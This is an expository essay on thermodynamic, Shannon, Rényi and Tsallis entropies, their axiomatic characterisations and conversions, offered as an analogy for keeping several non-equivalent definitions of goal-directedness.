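# The family of entropies as a model for keeping several definitions of goal-directedness

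## What are the four entropies, and why compare them with goal-directedness?

Entropy is the name of several different quantities in physics, statistics and communication theory. This section covers four, all still in use. The oldest comes from the study of heat and steam engines. The other three, named after Claude Shannon, Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis, measure how uncertain the outcome of a random event is, and they usually give different numbers for the same event.

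Goal-directedness seems to be in a similar position. It is the degree to which a system's behaviour works towards some outcome. For example, a bacterium that swims towards sugar appears to have more of it than a stone that rolls downhill. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions that are not equivalent, and the history of entropy is a useful precedent for judging whether that is a defect.

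### Thermodynamic entropy

Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, wanted to know how much work an engine can draw from heat. An ideal engine takes heat from a hot boiler, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest to a cold condenser. The two amounts of heat differ, but dividing each by the temperature at which it is transferred gives the same number. If the boiler is at 500 kelvin and the condenser at 250, an engine that takes in 1,000 joules gives off 500 and delivers 500 as work, so both ratios are 2 joules per kelvin. *Entropy?* (Gaudenzi, 2019), a history of the concept, explains that because the engine returns to its starting condition after every cycle and the ratios balance, heat divided by temperature must track a property of the bodies themselves. Clausius first called this property "transformation content". In 1865 he settled on "entropy", from the Greek for transformation,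 which he formed to resemble "energy".

Popovic (2017), in *Researchers in an Entropy Wonderland*, gives the modern form of the definition as dS = dQ/T, where dQ is a small amount of heat that a body receives reversibly and T is its temperature. Heat is received reversibly when the process is so gentle that a tiny change in the surroundings would make it run backwards. Entropy in this sense is a state function, meaning its value depends on the body's current condition and not on how the body got there. It is measured in joules per kelvin.

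Real processes are irreversible, and they increase total entropy even though total energy stays the same. If the same 1,000 joules flow straight from the boiler to the condenser with no engine in between, the boiler loses 2 joules per kelvin of entropy and the condenser gains 4, so the total rises by 2. Clausius generalized this in his statement of the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of the universe tends towards a maximum.

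A gas makes a cleaner example. Take one mole of an ideal gas (about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules that exert no forces on one another at a distance) in a cylinder, and let a large water bath hold it at temperature T. The gas pushes a piston outwards slowly until its volume has doubled. Its pressure at volume V is RT/V, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole and kelvin. Adding up pressure times change of volume from V to 2V gives the work done on the piston, RT ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. The energy of an ideal gas depends only on its temperature, which has not moved, so the bath must have supplied exactly that much heat. Dividing by T leaves

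ΔS = R ln 2 ≈ 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 5.76 joules per kelvin.

At 300 kelvin the heat is about 1,729 joules. At another temperature the heat would be different, but the entropy gained would be the same. The gas would also have gained the same entropy if it had rushed into an empty second chamber without taking in any heat, because it ends up in the same state. We would still need the slow route to calculate the entropy gained.

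The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained entropy in terms of molecules and probability, neither of which the account so far has relied on. In 1872 he tried to derive the second law from the way molecules collide. Josef Loschmidt objected that if the velocity of every molecule were reversed, a gas that had spread through a container would gather back into one half of it, so the law could not follow from mechanics alone. Boltzmann replied in 1877 by counting the possible arrangements of the molecules. He argued that all arrangements are equally likely, but that the gas is spread out in vastly more of them than it is bunched up. The formula associated with this idea is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements compatible with what one can measure from outside and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

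Counting arrangements gives the same result for the gas. Doubling the volume gives each molecule twice as many places to be, so for N molecules W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy grows by Nk ln 2. For a mole, Nk equals R, so the increase is R ln 2. Josiah Willard Gibbs covered cases where some arrangements are likelier than others. His formula is S = −k Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each arrangement and Σ means adding up the terms for all of them. When all W arrangements are equally likely, it reduces to k ln W.

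### Probability distributions, bits and nats

The other three entropies are calculated from a probability distribution (a list of non-negative numbers, one for each possible outcome, that add up to 1). They don't require a gas or a temperature. The example here is a source that emits letters one at a time, each chosen independently: A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, C with 1/8 and D with 1/8.

Two of the three also need a unit, because they use logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power of 2 that gives it, so log₂ 8 = 3. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon called the unit for base-2 logarithms the bit, short for binary digit, and credited the word to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two positions stores one bit, and N relays store N bits, since together they have 2 to the power N possible states. Logarithms suit this purpose because two identical punched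 cards should hold twice as much as one, even though the number of possible records is squared. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, which Shannon called the natural unit. Changing the base changes only the scale, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

### Shannon entropy

Shannon worked at Bell Labs on the engineering problem of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. The message's meaning was irrelevant to this problem, but it mattered that the message was one of many possible messages, some more likely than others, because a good code could exploit the difference. Telegraphers already did this in a small way by giving E, the most common English letter, the shortest signal, a single dot.

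To find out how much a code could save, he needed a measure of how much choice a source has. His was

H = −Σ p log p.

H is the average of −log p over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities p. The value of −log p is small for a likely outcome and large for a rare one. For the four letters it is 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so H is 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.75 bits per letter.

Shannon used this distribution as the first example of his coding results. His code writes A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split the digits back into letters without any spaces. A typical message of 8,000 letters has roughly 4,000 As, 2,000 Bs and 1,000 each of C and D, so it takes about 14,000 binary digits, or 1.75 per letter, which equals H. A code with two digits for every letter would need 16,000. If the four letters had been equally likely, H would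 have been 2 bits, its maximum for four outcomes, and no code could have averaged fewer than two digits per letter.

Shannon saw that his formula had the same form as entropy in statistical mechanics, cited Boltzmann, and adopted the name. He also proved that only this formula, up to the choice of unit, meets a short list of conditions. This kind of result is called a characterisation theorem.

### Rényi entropy and min-entropy

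The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi came to the subject from such lists of conditions. One of the most important properties of Shannon's entropy is additivity: the entropy of two independent experiments together is the sum of their entropies. In 1961 Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, pointed out that this property does not belong to Shannon's formula alone. A whole series of others has it too, one for every positive number α other than 1:

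H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α).

He called this the entropy of order α and argued for it on mathematical rather than practical grounds. Shannon's entropy is an ordinary average of the contributions −log p, and the new quantities are a different kind of average of the same contributions.

For order 2, the squares of the four probabilities sum to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/64 = 22/64, or about 0.344. The base-2 logarithm of that is −1.54, and dividing by 1 − 2 gives 1.54 bits. Higher orders give more weight to the likely outcomes. For the same source, order 3 gives 1.40 bits and order 10 gives 1.11. The formula is undefined at α = 1 because it would divide by zero, but its value approaches Shannon's 1.75 bits as α approaches 1, so Rényi treated Shannon's entropy as the member of order 1.

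As α grows without limit, the largest probability dominates the sum, and the entropy approaches the min-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the largest probability. Here the largest probability is 1/2, so the min-entropy is 1 bit. Moving probability between C and D, or merging them into a single letter, would not change it.

### Tsallis entropy

Constantino Tsallis, a physicist in Rio de Janeiro, had a different purpose. The usual statistical mechanics starts from the Gibbs formula and derives from it how likely a system is to be found at each energy. Tsallis (1988), in *Possible Generalization of Boltzmann-Gibbs Statistics*, put another entropy at the start and worked through the same derivation. He borrowed its main ingredient, a probability raised to a power q, from the study of multifractals, which are irregular structures whose roughness varies from place to place. With the physical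 constant in front set to 1, the formula is

S_q = (1 − Σ p^q) / (q − 1).

As q approaches 1, this formula too becomes −Σ p ln p, which gives the ordinary theory. For other values of q, the probability of a state follows a power law in its energy instead of falling off exponentially. Tsallis postulated the formula without deriving it from anything deeper, and he ended his paper by inviting others to apply it.

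The Tsallis entropy of order 2 reuses the sum of squares and is 1 − 22/64 = 42/64, or 0.656. It is the chance that two letters drawn independently from the source differ. The formula has no logarithm, so the result is not in bits. This entropy is also not additive. For pairs of letters, Shannon's entropy doubles to 3.5 bits, but the Tsallis entropy of order 2 rises only from 0.656 to 0.882.

Havrda and Charvát, working in Prague, had published the formula two decades earlier in *Quantification Method of Classification Processes* (1967). They wanted to measure how finely a classification divides up a set. They called the quantity structural α-entropy and remarked that it differed from Rényi's generalisation. Their version has a different constant in front, chosen so that an even split in two has an entropy of 1. With that constant, the four-letter source has an entropy of 1.31 at order 2 instead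 of 0.656. Tsallis's paper cites Rényi but not Havrda and Charvát, and physicists know the quantity by the name of Tsallis, who brought it into physics.

### Do the entropies disagree, or only use different scales?

The four entropies give one source the values 1.75, 1.54, 1 and 0.656. These differences need not mean much, since Celsius and Fahrenheit also give different numbers for the same temperature. The more important difference is that the entropies do not rank sources in the same order, as comparing the first source with a second, with probabilities 2/5, 2/5, 1/10 and 1/10, shows.

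| Measure | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/10, 1/10 | Four equal letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon (bits) | 1.75 | 1.72 | 2 |
| Rényi, order 2 (bits) | 1.54 | 1.56 | 2 |
| Min-entropy (bits) | 1 | 1.32 | 2 |
| Tsallis, order 2 | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.75 |

The first source is more uncertain by Shannon's measure, but the second is more uncertain by the other three. Both rankings are correct, because which source is less predictable depends on whether the task is to compress messages or to guess letters. Long messages from the second source compress slightly better, to about 1.72 binary digits per letter. But someone guessing the next letter will be right half the time with the first source and only two times in five with the second.

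### The question about goal-directedness

Definitions of goal-directedness mostly use a policy and a utility function. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how preferred it is. Only the order and relative spacing of these numbers matter, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the preferences they represent.

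People have used these to define "organised towards an outcome" precisely in several ways that are not equivalent. The definitions may be rival attempts at a single concept, so that at most one is right and the disagreement shows there is more work to do. Or they may be related as the entropies seem to be, as several exact quantities that share a name, each correct for its own question. In that case, two definitions that ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders would be no more of a problem than the differences between the entropies in the table above.

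Disagreement alone cannot decide between the two readings, since failed attempts disagree as well. Having a formula isn't enough to justify keeping a definition either. In 2023 Tsallis, in *Les sinueux chemins de l'entropie*, counted more than fifty entropy formulas in the literature, and Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, had already separated the promising generalisations from the "not so promising". Each of the better entropies has a reason to choose its formula over others, a definite question that it answers, and an exact relation to its neighbours, as when Rényi's entropy becomes Shannon's at order 1. We would want the same from definitions of goal-directedness.

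The four entropies may not all belong to one family. The Shannon, Rényi and Tsallis entropies are all functions of a probability distribution, and the last two reduce to Shannon's at order 1. Clausius's entropy is defined in terms of heat and temperature. Popovic regards the thermal part of thermodynamic entropy as a completely different kind of quantity from Shannon's. If that is right, Clausius's entropy shares a name with the other three but does not belong to their family.

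## Why do a few conditions force Shannon's formula?

Shannon's entropy came with a proof that, given three conditions, no other formula would do. Shannon wanted a number H for how uncertain we are about an outcome when all we know is the probabilities, and he thought it reasonable to ask for the following:

1. H is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities never makes it jump.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H grows with n. A fair die is more uncertain than a fair coin.
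3. If a choice happens in two stages, H for the whole choice is H for the first stage plus H for each possible second stage, weighted by the chance of reaching it.

The third condition is the chain rule, and it does most of the work. Shannon illustrated it with three outcomes that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We could pick one of them in a single draw. Or we could toss a fair coin, take the first outcome on heads, and on tails choose between the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Half of 2/3 is 1/3 and half of 1/3 is 1/6, so the two procedures give the same probabilities. They should then have the same uncertainty:

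H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

The factor of ½ appears because the second choice happens only half the time. The formula −Σ p log p passes this test. In bits, the left side is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459, and the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459. The min-entropy fails because the largest of the three probabilities is 1/2, so the left side is 1 bit, while the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.585, or about 1.29.

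The second stage can depend on how the first one turns out. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the mathematician Tom Leinster gives the example of tossing a coin and then, depending on the result, either rolling a die or drawing a card from a pack of 52. The chain rule gives 1 + ½ log₂ 6 + ½ log₂ 52, about 5.14 bits. A single draw from the 58 possible results, six with probability 1/12 and 52 with probability 1/104, has the same entropy.

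### From the conditions to the formula

Shannon's proof begins with A(n), the value of H for n equally likely outcomes. Picking one of eight equally likely outcomes amounts to tossing a fair coin three times, so the chain rule gives A(8) = 3A(2). In the same way, A(s^m) = m A(s) for any positive whole numbers s and m.

This relates A(8) to A(2), but it doesn't relate A(3) to A(2), because no power of 2 is also a power of 3. The growth condition lets us compare them. 3¹⁰ is 59,049, which lies between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Since A grows, 10A(3) must lie between 15A(2) and 16A(2), so A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). Higher powers narrow the range. 3¹⁰⁰ lies between 2¹⁵⁸ and 2¹⁵⁹, so the ratio is between 1.58 and 1.59. The only number inside every such interval is log₂ 3, about 1.585. The same argument works for any pair of numbers, so A(n) = K log n for some constant K, which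 is positive because A grows.

Without the growth condition, the chain rule would allow many functions other than the logarithm for n equally likely outcomes. One is the number of prime factors of n, counted with repeats. This count adds up over products, as a logarithm does. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, 7 has one, and their product, 84, has four. But the count falls from 3 at n = 8 to 2 at n = 9, which violates the growth condition.

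The next step covers probabilities that are fractions. Shannon's three outcomes can be written as 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, so we can produce them with a fair die: faces 1 to 3 stand for the first outcome, 4 and 5 for the second, and 6 for the third. Now treat the roll as a choice in two stages, first the outcome and then the face within its group. The whole roll has entropy K log 6. The second stage has entropy K log 3 with probability 1/2, K log 2 with probability 1/3, and nothing with probability 1/6, when only one face is left. By the chain rule,

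K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ K log 3 + ⅓ K log 2.

With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, H comes to 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333, or about 1.459, the same as before. In general, suppose there are N equally likely outcomes and group i contains nᵢ of them, so that pᵢ = nᵢ/N. The same subtraction gives

H = K log N − K Σ pᵢ log nᵢ = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

So we get the entropy of an uneven distribution by subtracting the entropy inside the groups from that of an even one.

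Some probabilities, such as 1/√2, are not fractions. But the fractions 7/10, 71/100, 707/1000 and so on get as close to 1/√2 as we like, and since H is continuous, the formula must hold there too. A condition like continuity is hard to avoid, because Leinster notes that, given the axiom of choice (a standard assumption of set theory), some wildly discontinuous functions obey the chain rule but are not multiples of Shannon's entropy.

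The constant K stays free, and choosing it amounts to choosing a unit, such as bits or nats.

### Khinchin's and Faddeev's versions

Two Soviet mathematicians later replaced parts of Shannon's list. Aleksandr Khinchin's version dates from 1953. *Generalized Shannon-Khinchin Axioms and Uniqueness Theorem for Pseudo-additive Entropies* (Ilić and Stanković, 2013) states it as four conditions: continuity, the chain rule, a maximum when all outcomes are equally likely, and expandability, which means that adding an outcome with probability zero changes nothing. This is a tidied version of Khinchin's list. According to *Beyond the Shannon-Khinchin Formulation* (2014), he called his conditions "properties" and put continuity and the maximum into one statement.

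Khinchin's list omits the growth condition because the two new conditions imply it. By expandability, adding an impossible outcome to r equally likely ones leaves the entropy unchanged. The result is a distribution over r + 1 outcomes, so its entropy can't exceed that of r + 1 equally likely ones. Hence A(r) is never larger than A(r + 1), and the rest of the proof is much like Shannon's.

Dmitry Faddeev, in 1956, got by with less. He assumed continuity, symmetry (the order in which we list the probabilities makes no difference) and a chain rule for the simplest case only, where one outcome splits in two:

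H(tp₁, (1 − t)p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = H(p₁, …, pₙ) + p₁ H(t, 1 − t).

Repeating this split gives the full chain rule. Faddeev didn't assume that entropy grows, or that it is largest for equal probabilities, so the logarithm has to be derived without those assumptions.

Continuity implies that the difference between A(n + 1) and A(n) shrinks to zero as n grows, where A(n) is the entropy of n equally likely outcomes. To pick one of n + 1 such outcomes, we can first settle whether it is the last one and, if it isn't, pick among the other n. When n is large, the answer to the first question is almost certainly no, so by continuity its entropy approaches zero, the entropy of an outcome that is certain. Proving that the difference also shrinks to zero takes a little more work. *A note on Shannon entropy* (2012) states the number theory result that completes the argument: a function that adds up over products,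 and whose successive differences shrink to zero, must be a constant times the logarithm. Counting prime factors fails here too, because every odd prime counts as 1 and the even number after it counts as at least 2, so the differences don't shrink to zero.

| Condition | Shannon | Khinchin | Faddeev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Growth with the number of equally likely outcomes | assumed | follows | follows |
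| Maximum at equal probabilities | follows | assumed | follows |
| An impossible outcome changes nothing | follows | assumed | follows |
| Order of outcomes is irrelevant | follows | follows | assumed |
| Chain rule | assumed in full | assumed in full | assumed for one split |

(The entries marked "follows" leave aside the trivial measure that is zero for every distribution.)

Furuichi's *A generalized Faddeev's axiom and the uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy* proves that Khinchin's conditions imply Faddeev's, as part of a more general result. For instance, symmetry follows from grouping equal outcomes, as in the proof above, because it doesn't matter which group of die faces we list first.

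Mathematicians have continued to reduce the list of conditions. Leinster drops symmetry and keeps only continuity and the full chain rule. In 1964 Lee kept symmetry but weakened continuity to measurability, which allows jumps and excludes only very badly behaved functions. Every version in the table requires the chain rule.

### What a characterisation theorem settles

Anyone who accepts Shannon's three conditions must accept his formula. So a person who prefers another measure must reject at least one condition, and we can ask which one and why. Conditions are usually easier to argue about than formulas, because each condition is a claim about how uncertainty should behave.

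The min-entropy is continuous and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, so anyone defending it has to give up the chain rule. That is sensible for someone who gets a single guess, since only the most likely outcome matters. Under the chain rule, uncertainty increases when a less likely outcome splits in two, but the split doesn't change the guesser's chance of being right.

The conditions still need justification, which the proof doesn't provide. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) justifies the chain rule on the grounds that the uncertainty of a choice is the same whether we evaluate it all at once or stage by stage. That seems a good reason to want some rule connecting the stages, but it is a weaker reason for this particular rule, which also specifies that the stages combine by addition and that the weights are the probabilities themselves.

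Ecologists have a reason to want multiplication instead. They have long used Shannon entropy to measure the diversity of a community, with p as each species' share of the population. Leinster, following the ecologist Lou Jost, imagines a plague that wipes out 90% of the species on a continent with a million equally common ones. Shannon entropy falls by only about 17%, which is less than the 21% or so it falls when a community of four equally common species loses one. The exponential of the entropy tracks the loss better, falling by 90% in the first case and 25% in the second. It obeys a chain rule in which the stages multiply, and Leinster proves that it is the only continuous measure that does so and equals n for n equally common species. Either quantity can be calculated from the other, so they rank communities identically. But engineers adding up binary digits and ecologists counting species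 have reasons to impose different conditions, and each set of conditions has its own uniqueness theorem.

Shannon wrote that his theorem and its assumptions were "in no way necessary for the present theory". He included the theorem mainly to make his definitions plausible, and expected their real justification to come from their consequences, especially the coding results. Right after the theorem he listed other properties that support the measure, for example that it is zero only when the outcome is certain and that it rises whenever the probabilities become more even.

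I think Shannon was right that the formula's usefulness matters more than the theorem. If the formula had satisfied the three conditions but answered no practical question, few people would have had a reason to calculate it. Still, a useful formula might have an equally good rival that nobody has thought of, and the theorem rules this out for anyone who needs the three conditions.

### A different starting point: lost information

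Shannon's conditions might lead to his formula only because of how he described uncertainty, and a slightly different description might lead to another formula. One way to check is to start from a different idea. *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) starts with processes instead of distributions. Each process takes every outcome to a definite result, and several outcomes may have the same result, so a process can lose information but never add any.

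Take the source from the previous section, which emits A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and suppose a faulty printer prints both C and D as C. The entropy drops from 1.75 bits to 1.5, so the printer loses 0.25 bits per letter. Baez and colleagues asked what a measure of such losses should be like, and they required three things:

- **Functoriality.** When one process follows another, the total loss is the sum of the two losses.
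- **Convex linearity.** If a coin that lands heads with probability λ decides which of two processes to run, the loss is λ times the first loss plus 1 − λ times the second.
- **Continuity.** A slight change in the process changes the loss only slightly.

The printer illustrates the second condition. With probability 3/4 the letter is A or B, and no information is lost. With probability 1/4 it is C or D, and the printer erases the distinction between these two equally likely letters, which loses 1 bit. The average loss is 0.25 bits, as before.

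They proved that any measure with these three properties is a constant times the drop in Shannon entropy between input and output. The conditions contain no logarithm, and the first two involve only sums and weighted averages.

The proof connects the new conditions to the old ones through the chain rule. Entropy here is the information lost when a process merges all of a distribution's outcomes into one. Running any process and then merging its outputs into one is the same as merging its inputs directly, so by functoriality, the loss in a process is the entropy of its input minus the entropy of its output. If a process forgets the second stage of a two-stage choice, its loss is also the weighted average of the second-stage entropies, by convex linearity. Setting these two expressions for the loss equal gives the chain rule, and Shannon's formula then follows from Faddeev's theorem.

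This result is less independent of the older theorem than it first looks, because its conditions contain the chain rule in another form and its final step uses that theorem. It still counts against the worry about wording, since a natural account of losing information leads to the same formula as a natural account of uncertainty.

Other routes also lead to Shannon's formula. *Thermodynamic Semirings* (2011) starts from machines that make yes-or-no decisions. It requires, for example, that a question carry as much information as its negation, and it proves that its conditions are equivalent to Khinchin's. *An axiomatic characterization of mutual information* (2021) starts from pairs of random variables and a measure of how much they have in common. When a variable is paired with itself, that measure must be a multiple of Shannon entropy. This proof also uses Faddeev's theorem.

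The weighted average is the easiest part of these conditions to change. Baez and colleagues found that if the weights are powers of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, the same argument leads to the Tsallis entropy.

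## How do the Rényi and Tsallis entropies arise, and how do they convert into each other?

Shannon's chain rule adds the entropy of the first stage to the average entropy of the second, weighted by the first-stage probabilities. We get the Rényi entropy if we keep the addition but use a different kind of average, and the Tsallis entropy if we keep the plain sum but change the weights from p to p^q.

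### Rényi's average

Additivity requires the chain rule to hold only when the two stages are independent, so it is a much weaker condition. All of Rényi's entropies are additive, but Rényi pointed out that mixtures of them are too, such as the average of the entropies of order 1 and order 2. He therefore needed a further condition to single out his family.

To find one, he allowed incomplete distributions, whose probabilities add up to less than 1. They describe an experiment whose result we can observe only some of the time. An incomplete distribution may consist of a single probability p, and by additivity its entropy h(p) must satisfy h(pq) = h(p) + h(q). If h is also continuous, and h(1/2) is 1 bit, then h(p) must be −log₂ p. Any distribution is a collection of such single probabilities, so the only remaining choice is how to combine their entropies into one number.

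The ordinary average, with the probabilities as weights, gives Shannon's entropy. But there are many other averages. Take any continuous function g that always rises or always falls, apply it to each number, average the results, and then undo g. Squaring gives the root mean square of positive numbers, and the logarithm gives the geometric mean. Rényi's choice was g(x) = 2^((1−α)x). Applied to −log₂ p, it gives p^(α−1), and the weight p turns this into p^α. Adding up and undoing g leaves

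H_α = log₂(Σ p^α) / (1 − α).

For the four-letter source, the contributions −log₂ p are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. At order 2, g(x) is 2^(−x), which turns them into 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their probability-weighted average is 0.344, and applying the inverse of g gives 1.54 bits, as before.

Most other averages would break additivity. The root mean square of the same contributions is 1.936 bits. If we toss a fair coin along with each letter, every contribution goes up by 1 bit, so the total entropy should also go up by 1 bit. The root mean square goes up by only 0.936 bits, to 2.872. With the exponential average, the extra bit halves every term, so the entropy goes up by exactly 1 bit.

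Rényi left open which functions g are compatible with additivity for entropy, but he answered the question for a related quantity, the information we gain when an observation replaces one distribution with another. For that quantity, g must be either linear, which gives the ordinary average, or exponential. The argument generalizes the one about the coin. Raising every contribution by y must raise the average by y, which happens only if g is linear or exponential. A later theorem, which Ilić and Stanković use in their proof, gives the same answer for entropy.

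The Rényi entropy also has its own chain rule. Petr Jizba and Toshihico Arimitsu used it in a list of conditions like Khinchin's in 2004, and Ilić and Stanković extended their result. The entropies of the two stages still add, but the second stage's entropy is an exponential average with the weights p^α / Σ p^α, called the escort distribution. For orders above 1, these weights exaggerate the differences between likely and unlikely outcomes.

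We can test this on the letters by first asking whether the letter is A. Yes and no are equally likely, so the answer gives 1 bit at every order, and the escort weights are 1/2 each. If the answer is yes, the letter is known and its squared probability is 1. If it is no, the remaining letters have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, whose squares sum to 3/8. At order 2, the exponential average for the second stage is −log₂ of (1 + 3/8)/2, or 0.54 bits, so the total is again 1.54 bits. An ordinary average would give 0.71 bits for the second stage, which makes the total too high.

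### Tsallis's weights

The chain rule for the Tsallis entropy is

S(both stages) = S(first stage) + Σ p^q S(second stage),

where the sum runs over the branches and p is the chance of reaching each one. When q is 1, this is Shannon's rule.

The weights have a simple explanation at q = 2, where the entropy is the chance that two independent draws differ. The draws either differ at the first stage or land in the same branch, where they may still differ. Both land in a branch of probability p with probability p², so the entropy within that branch has weight p². The same reasoning works for any whole number q from 2 upwards, because 1 − Σ p^q is the chance that q draws are not all alike, and all q land in a given branch with probability p^q. An order such as 1.3 doesn't correspond to a number of draws, so its weights need some other justification.

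Given the weights, the formula follows quickly. Suyari, in *Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin Axioms to Nonextensive Systems and the Uniqueness Theorem*, begins with n equally likely outcomes and writes f(n) for their entropy. To pick one of mn such outcomes, we can choose one of n groups and then one of the m members. Each group has probability 1/n, so the n weights add up to n × n^(−q), or n^(1−q), and

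f(mn) = f(n) + n^(1−q) f(m).

We could also choose among m groups of n, which gives f(m) + m^(1−q) f(n). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging shows that f(n) / (1 − n^(1−q)) is the same number for every n above 1. Calling this number 1/φ(q) gives f(n) = (1 − n^(1−q)) / φ(q).

This step is easier than it was for Shannon entropy. When q is 1, swapping m and n only turns f(n) + f(m) into f(m) + f(n), which puts no constraint on f, so the Shannon case needed the growth condition to get to the logarithm. For any other q, the two orders of choosing give different expressions for the same quantity, and setting them equal determines f up to a constant factor without the growth condition.

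Uneven probabilities go as they did with the die in the previous section. For 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 at order 2, with φ = 1, the whole roll has entropy f(6) = 5/6. We subtract the entropy inside the groups, which is 1/4 × 2/3 for the group of three faces and 1/9 × 1/2 for the group of two. That leaves 11/18, the same as 1 − (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36). The general result is

S_q = (1 − Σ p^q) / φ(q).

At any single order, φ only sets the unit. Tsallis's choice, q − 1, is the simplest. Havrda and Charvát's is 1 − 2^(1−q).

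Suyari also restricted how φ varies with the order q, so that the entropy approaches Shannon's as q approaches 1, but his condition was stronger than necessary. He required φ to have a well-defined slope on both sides of q = 1. Ilić, Stanković and Mulalić (2012), in *Comments on "Generalization of Shannon-Khinchin axioms to nonextensive systems"*, showed that φ needs a slope only at q = 1 itself. Their counterexample uses the Weierstrass function, which is continuous but has no slope anywhere. The correction does not change the entropy formula at any order.

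Furuichi's *On uniqueness theorems for Tsallis entropy and Tsallis relative entropy* uses only conditions modelled on Faddeev's. The entropy must be continuous for two outcomes and must not depend on the order of the probabilities. It must also follow the weighted rule when one outcome splits in two, and be positive for at least one pair of probabilities. Furuichi breaks three outcomes down in two ways, sets the results equal and derives a differential equation. Its solution is the Tsallis entropy times a positive constant. He also proves that his conditions and Suyari's are equivalent.

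Sumiyoshi Abe had published a theorem before either of them. Abe, in *Axioms and uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy*, kept Khinchin's other conditions and replaced the chain rule with

S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B|A) + (1 − q) S(A) S(B|A).

Here S(B|A) is the average entropy of the second stage, weighted by the escort distribution. For the Tsallis entropy, this rule is equivalent to the earlier one, despite the product term. By definition, 1 + (1 − q) S(A) equals Σ p^q, and multiplying the escort average by Σ p^q cancels the denominators and leaves the sum of p^q S(second stage). Unlike the earlier rule, Abe's contains q explicitly, which fixes the unit, so his theorem gives exactly Tsallis's formula with no free φ.

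If A and B are independent, S(B|A) is just S(B), and the rule becomes

S(A,B) = S(A) + S(B) + (1 − q) S(A) S(B).

This property is called pseudo-additivity. For two letters from our source at order 2, it gives 0.656 + 0.656 − 0.431, or 0.882. The direct calculation agrees, since the squares of the 16 pair probabilities sum to 0.344², or 0.118, and 1 − 0.118 is 0.882. Two drawn pairs differ if their first letters differ or their second letters do. Adding those two chances double-counts the cases where both differ, so the product is subtracted.

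Below order 1 the product term is positive, so the Tsallis entropy of two independent systems together is greater than the sum of their separate entropies. At order 1/2, one fair coin has a Tsallis entropy of 0.828, and two independent fair coins together have 2.

Ilić and Stanković tested whether other ways of combining entropies would work as well as Abe's rule. They allowed any operation that an increasing continuous function produces from ordinary addition. As long as the entropy of the second stage is still a plain escort average, the only rules that work have the same form as Abe's, which adds the two entropies and a constant multiple of their product.

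### Converting one into the other

The Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order contain the same sum, Σ p^q. Write T for the Tsallis entropy and R for the Rényi entropy in nats. Solving the definition of T for the sum gives Σ p^q = 1 + (1 − q)T, and putting this into Rényi's formula gives

R = ln(1 + (1 − q)T) / (1 − q).

For the letters at order 2, the Tsallis entropy of 0.656 converts to a Rényi entropy of −ln(1 − 0.656) = 1.07 nats, or 1.54 bits. The reverse conversion is T = (e^((1−q)R) − 1) / (1 − q). Anyone who knows one entropy at a given order can therefore calculate the other without seeing the distribution.

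For independent systems, the sums Σ p^q multiply. Rényi's formula takes the logarithm of the sum, so Rényi entropies add. Tsallis's formula has no logarithm, so Tsallis entropies are only pseudo-additive. They become additive when converted to Rényi entropies.

The conversion never changes a ranking either. If T rises slightly, R rises by 1/Σ p^q times as much, and that factor is always positive. So if one source has a higher Tsallis entropy of order 2 than another, it also has a higher Rényi entropy of order 2. For the same reason, the same distribution maximizes both entropies under a fixed constraint, such as a given average energy. The two entropies do differ in additivity, and physicists dispute how much that matters. But no one can defend the Tsallis entropy by claiming that it ranks distributions better than the Rényi entropy of the same order.

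### Orders 0, 1 and infinity

At order 0, every possible outcome contributes p⁰ = 1, whatever its probability, so the sum counts the n possible outcomes. The Rényi entropy is then log n and the Tsallis entropy is n − 1. Both are discontinuous, because the count jumps by one as soon as an impossible outcome gains any probability. Negative orders are worse, because a tiny probability raised to a negative power is huge. Rényi accepted only orders above 0.

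When the order q is close to 1, p^q is approximately p + (q − 1) p ln p, so the sum Σ p^q is about 1 + (q − 1) Σ p ln p. Substituting this into Tsallis's formula gives Shannon's entropy, −Σ p ln p, as q approaches 1. Rényi's formula has the same limit because ln(1 + x) is approximately x when x is small.

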